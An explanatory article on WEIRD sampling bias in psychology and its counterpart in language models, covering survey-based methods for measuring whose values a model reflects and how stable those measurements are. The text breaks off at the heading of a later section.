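# WEIRD bias in language models: how to measure it, and how far prompting and fine-tuning correct it

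## The WEIRD problem in psychology and its counterpart in language models

WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the societies that most participants in psychology experiments come from. The WEIRD problem is that psychologists long drew conclusions about human beings in general from this small and rather unusual part of humanity. Researchers have since found a similar skew in language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model is trained on an enormous body of text, and the people who wrote it are also unrepresentative of the world's population. When a model is given a questionnaire about values, its answers tend to resemble those of people in rich Western countries.

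This bias matters to a firm that uses a model to guess how customers in Nigeria will react to a product, and to someone in Jakarta who asks it for advice about an ageing parent. The two main ways to try to correct it are prompting, which means writing instructions into the text the model receives, and fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples. Which of them can work depends on what sort of bias this is, a question psychologists have argued about since before language models existed.

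### Who took part in the experiments

In 2008 the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett published a count of the participants in studies that leading journals in six branches of psychology had published between 2003 and 2007. He found that 68% came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which he defined as North America, Europe, Australia and Israel. Those countries held 12% of the world's population. Among first authors, 99% worked at Western universities and 73% at American ones. In the leading journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

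Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) built on Arnett's count in *The weirdest people in the world?* and gave the problem its name. They estimated that a randomly chosen American undergraduate was over 4,000 times more likely to take part in a study than a randomly chosen person from outside the West.

An unrepresentative sample does no harm if people everywhere respond alike. Henrich and colleagues accepted that researchers could generalise from a narrow sample if they had good evidence that the process in question varies little between populations, or if the sample came from near the middle of the human range. They reviewed comparative experiments on perception, fairness, spatial reasoning, moral judgement and several other subjects, and concluded that WEIRD participants were often at the far end of the range. They expected people across populations to have many similarities, but complained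 that researchers could not identify them from the existing data.

"The weirdest people in the world?" deliberately left out personal values and personality traits because researchers already expected those to differ between societies. Most tests for WEIRD bias in language models measure such values. The term therefore has a slightly different meaning when applied to AI. Psychologists mistakenly treated one population's results as universal, whereas a model may contain plenty of information about how values differ and still answer like one population by default.

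### Two cases: an illusion and a game

The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two lines of equal length, one ending in ordinary arrowheads and the other in fins that splay outwards. Most readers of psychology textbooks see the line with the splayed fins as longer. In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits showed the figure to children and adults in 16 groups around the world. They measured the strength of the illusion by how much longer the line with arrowheads had to be before people judged the two equal. For American undergraduates it had to be about a fifth longer, while for San foragers of the Kalahari the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers suggested that people who grow up around carpentered corners learn to see such fins as signs of depth. Henrich and colleagues made the case one of their leading examples, and asked what a researcher can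 safely assume does not vary if something as basic as judging the length of a line does.

The evidence for the Müller-Lyer example now looks weak. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that the cultural explanation is almost certainly false. They point to nine children in north India, blind from birth with cataracts until they were treated, who all showed the illusion on every version of the figure within hours of first seeing clearly. Blindfolded people who trace the figure in raised ridges also feel the illusion, almost as strongly as sighted people see it (a length ratio of 1.3 by touch and 1.28 by eye). The original data also have problems. Segall's team discarded many respondents whose answers looked confused, in some groups more than half, and including everyone moves the Zulu result close to the Western ones. The Bété of the Ivory Coast showed a very weak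 illusion even though they lived in rectangular houses with rectangular doors and windows. One person running the test admitted to an urge to correct people who gave the unexpected answer.

These objections weaken the carpentry explanation most, but they also weaken the finding of variation itself, because the discarded answers and uncertain translations mainly affected the non-Western groups. The broader claim about perception has newer support. *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, a reply to Amir and Firestone, reports profound differences on several other illusions between British and American city-dwellers, people in a developing Namibian town and rural Namibian villagers. *Culture literally changes how we see the world* (Rogers, 2025) gives figures for the Coffer illusion, a pattern in which viewers can see either rectangles or circles: 96% of Himba participants from rural Namibia saw circles first,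 while 97% of the British and American participants saw rectangles. What a person notices first is a less precise measure than the apparent length of a line, but a gap of that size is hard to attribute to careless testing.

Henrich's other well-known case concerns fairness in the ultimatum game, in which one player, the proposer, receives a sum of real money and offers part of it to an anonymous stranger, the responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; if not, both get nothing. Students in industrialised countries typically offer 40% to 50% and often refuse offers below about 30%. A purely selfish responder would accept any offer above zero, and a selfish proposer who knew this would offer the minimum. By the 1990s some economists took the students' behaviour as evidence of an evolved, universal sense of fairness.

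Researchers then took the game to 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Henrich and colleagues report results for 15 societies from the later phase of this work, which included non-student American adults. The Americans made the second-highest average offer, behind the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea. In the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, they gave more than anyone else and nearly double what the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia gave. The researchers also calculated which offer would earn a proposer the most money, given how often people in each society refused. For the Americans, that offer was five times as high as in 70% of the other societies. In almost half of the societies, people grew more willing to refuse as offers became too generous, which undergraduates do not do.

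Population differences of this kind had already misled theorists. One group built an evolutionary model of the game and found that it matched the students' behaviour only after they added reputation, which let players learn how their partners had treated others. They took this result as an insight into the human species. Henrich and colleagues remark that if all the group's data had come from Tsimane villages, the model would have fitted without reputation and nobody would have looked for it.

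What the game measures is debatable. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, accept that the participant pool is too narrow but suggest that players in different places may understand the situation differently. If one player sees the money as a gift that carries obligations and another sees it as a windfall, they could play differently even if they have the same sense of fairness. The same doubt applies to any questionnaire, including one given to a language model.

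### Whether the samples have broadened

The 2010 paper became one of the most cited in the field, with more than 17,000 citations according to *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026), but the samples psychologists study have changed little. A repeat of Arnett's count for 2014 to 2018 found that the share of American samples had fallen by roughly ten percentage points, and Petrutiu and colleagues note that other English-speaking and Western European countries made up the difference. Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) reviewed all 1,217 studies of human participants that six leading journals published in 2024 and found that 59% of the samples were still from the United States. In *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants*, Awad (2025) found that 9% of samples in the journal *Psychological Science* in early 2023 came from outside the West,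 compared with 10% in both 2014 and 2017.

Samples in British journals look more varied, though partly because of poor reporting. Petrutiu and colleagues examined 1,293 samples from five journals of the British Psychological Society between 2021 and 2023. Western countries supplied 67.6% of them, Asia 9.9% and Africa 1.2%. The articles gave no country for another 13.1%, and excluding those samples raises the Western share to about 78%.

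Psychological research has spread unevenly beyond WEIRD societies. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* finds that the origin of psychological research became less WEIRD over those years, and attributes most of the change to publications from China. *WEIRD-Confucian Comparisons*, which draws on nearly 1.5 million abstracts and 60 large cross-cultural projects, finds that societies of Confucian heritage dominate research on non-WEIRD populations, while Pacific Island, Caribbean, Middle African and Central Asian societies barely appear. A result for "non-WEIRD people" may therefore be a result for East Asians, and anyone who uses this literature to check or correct a language model inherits the same gaps.

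### Objections to the critique

The main empirical challenge came from *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello, O'Donnell et al., 2018), which tried to replicate 28 published findings. Each experiment was run on about half of 125 samples, which together included 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the 28 findings held up. Effect sizes differed little between more and less WEIRD cultures. How much a result varied depended more on the effect being tested than on who the participants were or where they took part.

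This is evidence against the idea that every psychological result differs between countries, but the sample was less diverse than the number of countries suggests. About 39% of the participants were in the United States, and most of the rest came from university pools or an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Awad warns that highly educated people in non-Western countries tend to resemble Western participants, so such samples can understate cultural differences. A later reanalysis found that the data had little statistical power to detect cultural variation, although other ways of measuring culture did not overturn the original conclusion.

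*Many Labs 2* also provides little evidence that values are similar across countries. The effects it measured are usually differences between two conditions or links between two measures within the same sample, whereas values surveys record average answers. Rewording a question might shift answers by the same amount in Sweden and Egypt even if Swedes and Egyptians give very different answers on average.

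Some psychologists reject the demand for broad samples on principle. Sherman (2024), in *There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research*, defends convenience samples, meaning whoever is easy to recruit, as critical to basic research. This defence holds when an experimenter wants to know whether a mental process can occur at all, since a few people are enough to show that it can, but it does not justify using such samples to describe what a population thinks. Using a language model to represent the views of Kenyans, or of people in general, is also an attempt to describe what a population thinks.

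Other critics find the division into WEIRD and non-WEIRD too crude, and Henrich and his co-authors, who coined the term, agree. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) cites their comparison with a biologist who discovers penguins and then classes all other animals, from cobras to robins, as "non-penguins". They also warned against placing all societies on a single line from more to less WEIRD, and against treating the five letters as a theory of why people differ. The encyclopedia suggests cultural distance as an alternative. This is a measure of how differently two populations answer the same survey, and researchers can compute it with the United States or any other society as the reference point. Correcting a model so that its answers move away from the American average does not necessarily bring them closer to the Kenyan average, so researchers need to compare them with Kenyans'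 own answers to find out.

### The survey behind most of the comparisons

Such a comparison needs data on what people in many countries think, and researchers on language models most often use the World Values Survey (WVS). Teams of social scientists have repeated this survey in waves since 1981. In each country they interview a representative sample of adults, usually face to face and in local languages, so the survey includes farmers and people who never go online. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 in more than 60 countries.

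The questionnaire has nearly 300 questions. Respondents are asked, for example, how important God is in their lives on a scale from 1 to 10, whether most people can be trusted, and whether divorce is ever justifiable. For each question, the survey gives the share of people in each country who chose each answer. A researcher can put the same question to a model and see which country's distribution its answers most closely match. In an early comparison of this kind, ChatGPT was closest to the United States, New Zealand and Germany, according to OECS.

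The survey's questions came largely out of Western social science, and people in Oslo and Addis Ababa may understand a ten-point scale of justifiability differently, which is the same concern Baumard and Sperber raised. But the survey includes many people who hardly ever appeared in studies published in psychology journals.

### How a language model comes by its answers

A model's first and longest stage of training consists of predicting text. Developers gather web pages, books, articles and computer code and cut them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then compares those probabilities with the token that really followed and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the real token becomes more probable.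 Over the whole collection, training looks for the parameters θ that make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, and the expression after the bar stands for all the tokens before x_t. A model that did this perfectly would reproduce the frequencies in its training text. If three quarters of the passages with a given opening continue with "yes", it would give "yes" a probability of 75%. The procedure includes no check on whether those passages came from a representative sample of people.

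This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, then collect judgements about which of two answers is better and train it to produce more of the preferred kind. The judgements come from human raters or from other models that follow written guidelines. Developers also train recent models at length on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Raters and guideline writers have their own values, so post-training can add a skew, remove one or replace it with another. Experiments are needed to determine how much each stage contributes.

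A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the trained model, including any instructions. In the notation above, a model gives a particular answer to a survey question with probability p_θ(answer | prompt, question), and a new prompt changes only the text after the bar, not the parameters θ. "Answer as a person from Ghana" is an example of a country prompt. Anyone can write one with almost no effort, but it only affects answers when it is included.

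Fine-tuning changes θ itself by training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as Ghanaians' answers to a survey. Because the parameters change, the effect persists whatever the next user types, but fine-tuning can also disturb abilities that nobody meant to change. It requires suitable data and access to either the parameters or a company's fine-tuning service.

The skew in the text has several causes, which compound one another. About two billion people do not use the internet. People who cannot read and write leave no text, so their views reach a model only if someone else writes them down. English's share of the web is far larger than its speakers' share of the world's population, and many languages with millions of speakers have little written material online. Even among people who are online, a minority does most of the writing, and developers then filter what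 they collect for quality, often by how closely it resembles edited prose. Each step increases the share of text from educated and well-connected people. The remaining contributors resemble the research participants Arnett described, although there are vastly more of them.

### The comparison with a biased sample

Survey statisticians usually correct a sample that has too many people from one group by giving more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups. Suppose two groups have equal populations, and 80% of group A would say yes to a question but only 30% of group B would. If group A supplies 90% of the respondents, the raw result is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 75% yes, while the true figure for both groups together is 55%. A pollster who knows the real proportions can correct the result to 55% by giving each respondent from B a weight of 5 and each respondent from A a weight of about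 0.56.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each person's weight, 100 respondents weighted in this way carry about as much information as 36 from an evenly drawn sample, because the result now depends heavily on ten people. If nobody from B had answered, weighting could not help, since any multiple of zero is zero, and the pollster would have to interview people from B.

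Training text resembles the lopsided sample in this example. A base model trained on it would lean towards 75%. A country prompt is a sort of reweighting, because naming group B steers the model towards patterns it learned from text that fits group B. If the model learned enough from that text, its answer should fall towards 30%.

Weighting can correct a group's share of a sample but not which of its members are included, and this weakness also applies to language models. If the members of B who answer surveys or write online are mostly urban graduates, counting each of them five times gives urban graduates more influence without adding any farmers.

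A model differs from a survey in other respects. A pollster knows which group each respondent belongs to, while most text carries no label for its author's country or schooling, so a model can connect opinions with populations only through indirect signs such as language, place names and topic. Anyone can also check the arithmetic of the weights a pollster uses to correct a sample. There is no equivalent check on a correction made by prompting, and post-training may have taught the model to avoid the answer that the population would give.

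The largest difference is that training text can describe populations that wrote almost none of it, whereas a survey records nothing about people who never took part. Other people may have written about those populations in news reports, ethnographies, travel writing and the published tables of surveys like the WVS, so a model may still learn something about them. Some of that information will be accurate, but some will reflect outsiders' views, and a prompt that draws on it can produce a stereotype when the user wanted the population's own opinions.

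So for each population, someone has to find out whether the model already has knowledge that a prompt can draw out or needs new data. If it has the knowledge, a suitable prompt should bring its answers closer to those of real people from that population, on questions whose answers were not used to write the prompt. If it doesn't, it will still answer when told to respond as a person from that population, but it will be guessing, and better instructions will not supply the missing knowledge.

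## How to measure whose answers a model gives, and whether the measurement is stable

To find out whose answers a model gives, researchers choose a survey with national data, adapt its questions, collect the model's answers several times or under several wordings, and calculate how far those answers are from each country's. Some of the choices made at each step can change the result by as much as the difference between two countries.

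### Putting a survey to a model

Researchers often use questions from the World Values Survey, after removing those that make no sense for a model, such as questions about income or health. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, kept 144 opinion questions from the seventh wave, with data from 66 countries and territories. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, kept 143 and made some less personal, for instance by changing "your life" to "human life". Such rewording reduces refusals, but the model then answers a slightly different question from the one people answered.

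Researchers also have to decide who the model should answer as. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) told the model it was "an average human being" responding to a survey question. They then gave it the question and the answer scale, and told it to reply with only a number or letter. Because small changes in wording can change a model's answer, they repeated the survey with nine variations on the opening, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", and averaged the results.

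A model assigns a probability to every possible reply, but many studies record only the most probable one, a method known as greedy decoding. A model that gives "agree" a probability of 51% then looks the same as one that gives it 99%. Researchers can capture the difference by reading the probabilities directly, where the developer makes them available, or by asking the same question many times and counting the replies.

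Libovický compared greedy decoding with repeated sampling on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. He scaled all answers from 0 to 1 and measured distance as the squared difference between the model's average answer and a country's, averaged over the questions. The distance between the United States and the United Kingdom is 0.009, and between Germany and Iran 0.069. One Mistral model, told to explain its reasoning before each answer, was 0.022 from the United States with sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. Changing only the decoding method therefore took the model from answers similar to a Western population's to a distance more than twice that between Germany and Iran. Greedy answers were further from the American averages in all eight combinations of model and prompt type. About 100 samples gave a stable estimate, but most of the earlier studies he reviewed had used between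 one and ten.

Researchers can also ask the model to state the whole distribution of answers, such as 31% for the first option and 4% for the second. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, did this ten times per question and averaged the results. They cite earlier research in which such stated distributions came closer to human opinion than sampling or direct probabilities did. They also cite correlations above 0.96 between the distributions that models stated under original and altered prompts, which makes them much more stable than single answers usually are.

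A stated distribution tests what a model can report about a population, while sampled answers show how it responds by default. A firm that wants to forecast Nigerian opinion needs the stated distribution. Someone worried about the values in ordinary advice needs something closer to sampled answers.

Researchers also have to decide how to weight the human respondents and which survey years to use. Tao and colleagues averaged each country's surveys from 2005 to 2022, while Daryani and colleagues used the most recent one as their main target. If a country's values changed quickly over those years, the two studies could be comparing models with rather different populations.

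### Correlation of average answers

The simplest measure of agreement compares averages. For one question, a researcher takes the average answer in each country, h_c, and the average answer of a model that has been told to respond as a person from that country, m_c. The Pearson correlation is then:

r = Σ(h_c − h̄)(m_c − m̄) / √[Σ(h_c − h̄)² × Σ(m_c − m̄)²]

The sums run over countries, and h̄ and m̄ are the averages across all countries. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value means that countries with higher averages in the survey also have higher averages in the model's answers.

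A model's country averages can correlate perfectly with the real ones (r = 1) without matching any of them. Adding two points to every country's average on the importance of God leaves r unchanged, and so does halving every difference between countries. Correlation is therefore a poor test of a correction for WEIRD bias, since a prompt could put the countries in the right order and still leave every country's average too secular.

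Some researchers instead calculate r across questions for a single country. But people almost everywhere say that family is very important, and few anywhere approve of stealing, so questions like these raise a model's correlation with every country.

### Distance on the cultural map

The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map turns the answers to ten survey questions into a point on a plane. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), measures how important religious doctrine is in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and measures how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives.

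A table in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that five of the questions mainly determine the position between survival and self-expression. They ask how happy the respondent is, whether most people can be trusted, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether the respondent has signed a petition, and whether the country should put order and stable prices ahead of free speech and a greater say for citizens. The position on the traditional–secular axis depends mainly on questions about how important God is, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, respect for authority, and whether children should learn obedience and faith or independence and determination.

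Tao and colleagues reconstructed the map from 393,536 interviews in the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS), which combine the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. They standardised each question by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a ten-point scale would not count for more than a yes-or-no question. Principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the ten answers that varies most between respondents, and a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. A rotation of the two axes tied each question mainly to one of them. Finally, the researchers rescaled the results to match the published map:

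x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

PC1 and PC2 are a respondent's scores on the two sums, x is the position between survival and self-expression, and y is the position between traditional and secular. A country's point is the average over its respondents. To place a model, the researchers standardised its answers with the human means and standard deviations and applied the same weights and rescaling. The distance between a model m and a country c is the length of the straight line between them:

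d = √[(x_m − x_c)² + (y_m − y_c)²]

To give a sense of scale, GPT-4o, with no country named in the prompt, was 0.2 from Finland and 4.1 from Jordan.

The map is easy to read, but its two axes account for only 39% of the variation in the ten answers. Errors on different questions can also cancel out. A model whose answers are too permissive on abortion and rate God as too important could still land on the right point of the traditional–secular axis.

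Map distances from different studies are also hard to compare. Daryani and colleagues weighted the questions on each axis equally instead of using principal components, and the average country on their map is only 0.40 from the centre. An error of 0.4 would be serious on their map but minor on Tao's.

### Wasserstein distance and the spread ratio

Correlation and map distance both start from average answers, so neither shows whether a model reproduces the disagreement within a population. The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions. It is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compare models with opinion surveys because survey answers usually have an order.

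In this invented example, people and a model answer a question with four options, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree").

| Answer | People | Model | People, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

For ordered answers one step apart, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals, here 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.8. Counting the moves gives the same result. To turn the human distribution into the model's, 10% must move three steps from answer 1 to answer 4, 20% two steps from answer 2, and 10% one step from answer 3.

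Dividing by 3, the largest possible distance on a four-point scale, gives a normalised distance of 0.27, which can be compared with results from questions with more or fewer options. Santurkar and colleagues subtract the normalised distance from 1 to get an alignment score, here 0.73.

The average answer is 3.0 for people and 3.8 for the model. The standard deviations are 1.0 and 0.4, so the spread ratio (the model's standard deviation divided by the human one) is 0.4. The model's answers lean too far towards agreement and vary much less than people's.

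A study that reports only the Wasserstein distance cannot distinguish a model with the wrong average from one with the right average but no variation in its answers. If the model had chosen answer 3 every time, its average would be exactly right and its spread ratio would be 0, but its Wasserstein distance from the same people would still be 0.8.

Other measures of how distributions differ ignore the order of the answers. Total variation distance, which *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports alongside Wasserstein, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of percentages, or 0.4 in the example. It depends on how much probability is misplaced but not on how far. Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common choice, also treats all mismatches between categories alike, which *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as inappropriate for agree–disagree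 scales. In its usual form it would be infinite in the example, because the model gives no probability to two answers that people chose.

Alignment scores tend to look high, so they need a baseline. Liu and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek-R1 an average score of 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt, a gap of only 0.11 between two of the extremes among 66 countries. As a baseline, they calculated how well the average of all human answers matched each country. DeepSeek-R1 scored well on Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, but the human average matched all three even better, so the model's high scores are little evidence that it represents those countries in particular.

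The spread ratio depends heavily on how researchers collect the answers. Greedy decoding with one prompt gives a ratio of 0 whatever the model has learned, and random variation between a model's samples does not necessarily correspond to disagreement between people. Daryani and colleagues calculate a similar ratio for the spread between countries, rather than between people within a country. On the traditional–secular axis, the countries as Claude Opus 4.8 described them were 0.65 times as spread out as the real ones.

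### How much of a model's position is noise

All these measures assume that a model would give much the same answers if the survey's instructions changed slightly. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested this assumption on the ten questions of the cultural map. Their 12 models included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, several small open models from the United States, Europe and China, and AceGPT-7B, which is aimed at Arabic speakers.

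They wrote 30 instructions for the model, combining the ten descriptions of a respondent from Tao and colleagues with three tones. The standard tone was neutral, the friendly one invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and the combative one told it to answer directly and decisively. The text of the questions stayed the same. They also gave each model one fixed prompt ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance element in its replies. For each model m and question q they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

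NSR(m, q) = [σ_seed(m, q) + σ_prompt(m, q)] / σ_culture(q)

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers across the ten seeds, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation across the 30 instructions. The denominator, σ_culture, is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. When the ratio is above 1, the noise in a model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models.

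The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 model-question pairs with enough answers, and above 2 for 14 of them. The median was 0.87. The worst ratio was 5.56, for AceGPT-7B on abortion. Abortion was also the least reliable question, with a median ratio of 1.38, while the question about children's qualities had a median of 0. A larger commercial model was not necessarily more reliable, since the ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on only two for GPT-4o-mini.

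Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 map units and Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. The researchers compare the largest shifts with the distances between actual countries. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer than it gave to the reference prompt under 25 of the 29 other instructions. The question still looked fairly reliable across all the models, partly because GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B gave the maximum of 10 every time they answered.

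Two models could not be placed on the map. Llama3.1-8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 instructions, and AceGPT-7B refused the one on national pride. Models tend to refuse the sensitive questions that separate countries most clearly, so the missing answers are not random. Nguyen and Ahmad first reworded the question about God to avoid refusals by AceGPT-7B, but the rewording made it the noisiest of the ten questions. When they restored the survey's own wording, the question's median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

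The 42% figure depends on which models the study included, because the "signal" in the formula is the spread between models, not between countries. Replacing some of the 12 models with others that resemble one another would raise every ratio, even if the remaining models' answers did not change. A ratio above 1 means that one answer cannot reliably distinguish a model from the others in the study, but the model's answers could still be clearly closer to Sweden's than to Egypt's.

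The formula is also strict because it adds the two kinds of noise, whereas independent sources of variation combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Combining them that way would reduce the ratio for Qwen2.5-7B on national pride from 1.41 to about 0.99. Commercial models also received the 30 instructions at their default settings, so the formula probably counts some of GPT-4o's random variation twice.

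The ratio describes a single answer, and averaging over many wordings reduces that noise. Averaging does not remove the effect of tone, because each position in the tone comparison was already an average over ten wordings. A study that averages over ten neutral prompts will get a steady result, but ten combative prompts can give a considerably different one. Tone is therefore the stronger objection to giving a model precise coordinates.

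### Reversed scales, cover letters and forced choices

Reordering the answer options can change a model's answers more than rewording the instructions. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four families of open models kept their most common answer when the presentation changed. On opinion and value questions, consistency was 0.888 when the instruction was paraphrased and 0.328 when the options were reordered. On factual questions with a known answer, consistency under reordering was 0.485. That is surprisingly low for models that can answer many such questions, and some of the effect may come from how the study matched reordered options with their original content. Even so, the contrast with paraphrasing suggests that testing ten synonyms for "average human being" would miss a larger source of instability, the order of the options.

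Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested the same weakness in five larger models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used 180 questions with human answers from 15 countries and reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important". They also compared replies in numbers with replies in words. These format changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

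The researchers tested whether indirect questions would give more stable answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked the five models which applicant they preferred. The models' preferences shifted when they had to give reasons before their ratings, and on some dimensions when they answered as a career coach instead of a hiring manager. An indirect test is therefore not necessarily more stable than a questionnaire.

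Khan and colleagues' clearest example concerns an earlier finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. They asked the model to choose between saving people from one country and people from another. It ranked the countries when it had to answer on a four-point scale with no neutral option. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option in every comparison, and the ranking disappeared.

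Khan and colleagues also examined extrapolation, inferring a model's general agreement with a culture from its agreement on a few issues. They used Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which include individualism, attitudes to unequal power and long-term orientation. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on some of the dimensions and checked whether the groups matched those based on all six. With one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance for both the models and the human data. A model that gives Egyptian answers about religion may therefore not give Egyptian answers about authority at work, and the same caution applies to surveys of people. The comparison between models and humans is less informative because each model answered for a different fifth of the countries.

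The steerability test measured whether a prompt can make a model answer like a person from a given country. With a standard country prompt, the average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. An automatically optimised prompt that included example answers reduced this ratio to 1.94, so a country's answers were still closer, on average, to another country's than to a model's.

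Part of that gap probably comes from comparing a model's individual choices with national averages, which lie nearer the middle of the scale and so nearer to one another. Daryani and colleagues got much better results from newer models by asking for distributions. When the prompt named a country, the models' average distance from its real position was between 0.15 and 0.24, while the average country is 0.40 from the centre of the map. Khan's result is a strong reason to be wary of single forced answers, but it does not show that country prompts fail in general. The researchers write that their work does not make such evaluations "fundamentally invalid".

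### Right averages with the wrong pattern

A stable measurement can still miss how a population's answers to different questions are related. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in public life may also be more likely to think that mothers of small children should stay at home, and the strength of such links varies between societies. Measures that take one question at a time cannot detect whether a model reproduces these links.

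Libovický calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, across respondents for people and across repeated runs of the questionnaire for models. He calls the difference between two of these tables of correlations the self-correlation distance. It ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations and from 1.17 to 2.13 between models and Americans. The Mistral model whose averages came closest to the American ones, at 0.022, had a self-correlation distance of 1.62. Its answers were also more strongly correlated with one another than people's are.

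Some of that consistency may come from the procedure, because each run took place in a single conversation and the model could refer back to its earlier answers. The models were also small and are now old. Still, the finding shows that a low average distance is not enough to conclude that a set of model runs can stand in for a sample of people. A market researcher who wants to know which opinions go together among Kenyan customers would need to check those links separately, even if every average were correct.

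### What remains of the Western lean

These objections rule out precise claims about a single model that rest on one prompt and one order of answers, such as the claim that it is closer to Finland than to the Netherlands. They do much less to undermine the general lean. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, all ten models that could be placed on the map fell in its self-expression half under neutral instructions, with x between 0.88 and 6.05, although they came from American, European and Chinese developers. Random noise would have scattered them across both halves. Their positions on the other axis were less consistent, ranging from −1.72, on the traditional side, to 3.96, on the secular side.

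A shared error could still bias every model's answers in the same direction. In the wording that Tao and colleagues used and Nguyen and Ahmad repeated, three of the five questions on the self-expression axis list the self-expressive answer first: very happy, most people can be trusted, and have signed a petition. Neither study reversed the order, so any tendency to choose the first option would look like a cultural lean on those questions.

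This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because studies using other methods also find a lean. Liu and colleagues used stated distributions on 144 questions and found DeepSeek-R1 closest to the United States. Daryani and colleagues tested four models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus placed countries too far towards self-expression even when the prompt named the country. The average error was between 0.04 and 0.12 on a map where the average country is 0.40 from the centre. The fourth model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, showed no such error. The lean is therefore common but not universal, and it is fairly small in recent models when the prompt names a country.

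The measured bias also depends on the survey. Sukiennik, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, used Hofstede's dimensions and found that models represented all countries as very similar, near the middle of almost every dimension. This also misrepresents non-Western populations, but correcting it would mean making the answers for different countries less alike, whereas correcting a lean towards self-expression would mean shifting them all in one direction.

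Most of this evidence also comes from questions in English. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) postponed a multilingual version of its test because translation could change the meaning of delicate questions. Testing only in English keeps translation from affecting the comparison between models, but the results may not describe the answers that someone in Cairo receives in Arabic.

### What a trustworthy measurement reports

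Nguyen and Ahmad recommend fixing the instructions in advance and giving a margin of uncertainty with every map position, and Khan and colleagues recommend registering the whole design before the experiment. Together with the other problems above, this suggests that a reader should look for the following:

- the exact model version, date, language, questions and instructions, and any changes to the survey's wording
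- how the researchers obtained the answers (most probable reply, repeated samples or stated distributions) and how many they collected
- results with the answer options reversed and with at least one other tone
- the number of refusals for each question, reported separately from the answers
- the survey years and weights behind the national figures
- results for individual questions as well as any overall score, with the difference in averages and the spread ratio alongside the Wasserstein distance
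- a margin of uncertainty for each comparison (Daryani and colleagues found Gemini 0.024 closer to the real countries than Claude, but the interval ran from −0.007 to 0.055, so the two may be equally accurate)
- a human baseline, such as the distance between two real countries or the score that the worldwide average would get

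## What tests of GPT-4 and later models found

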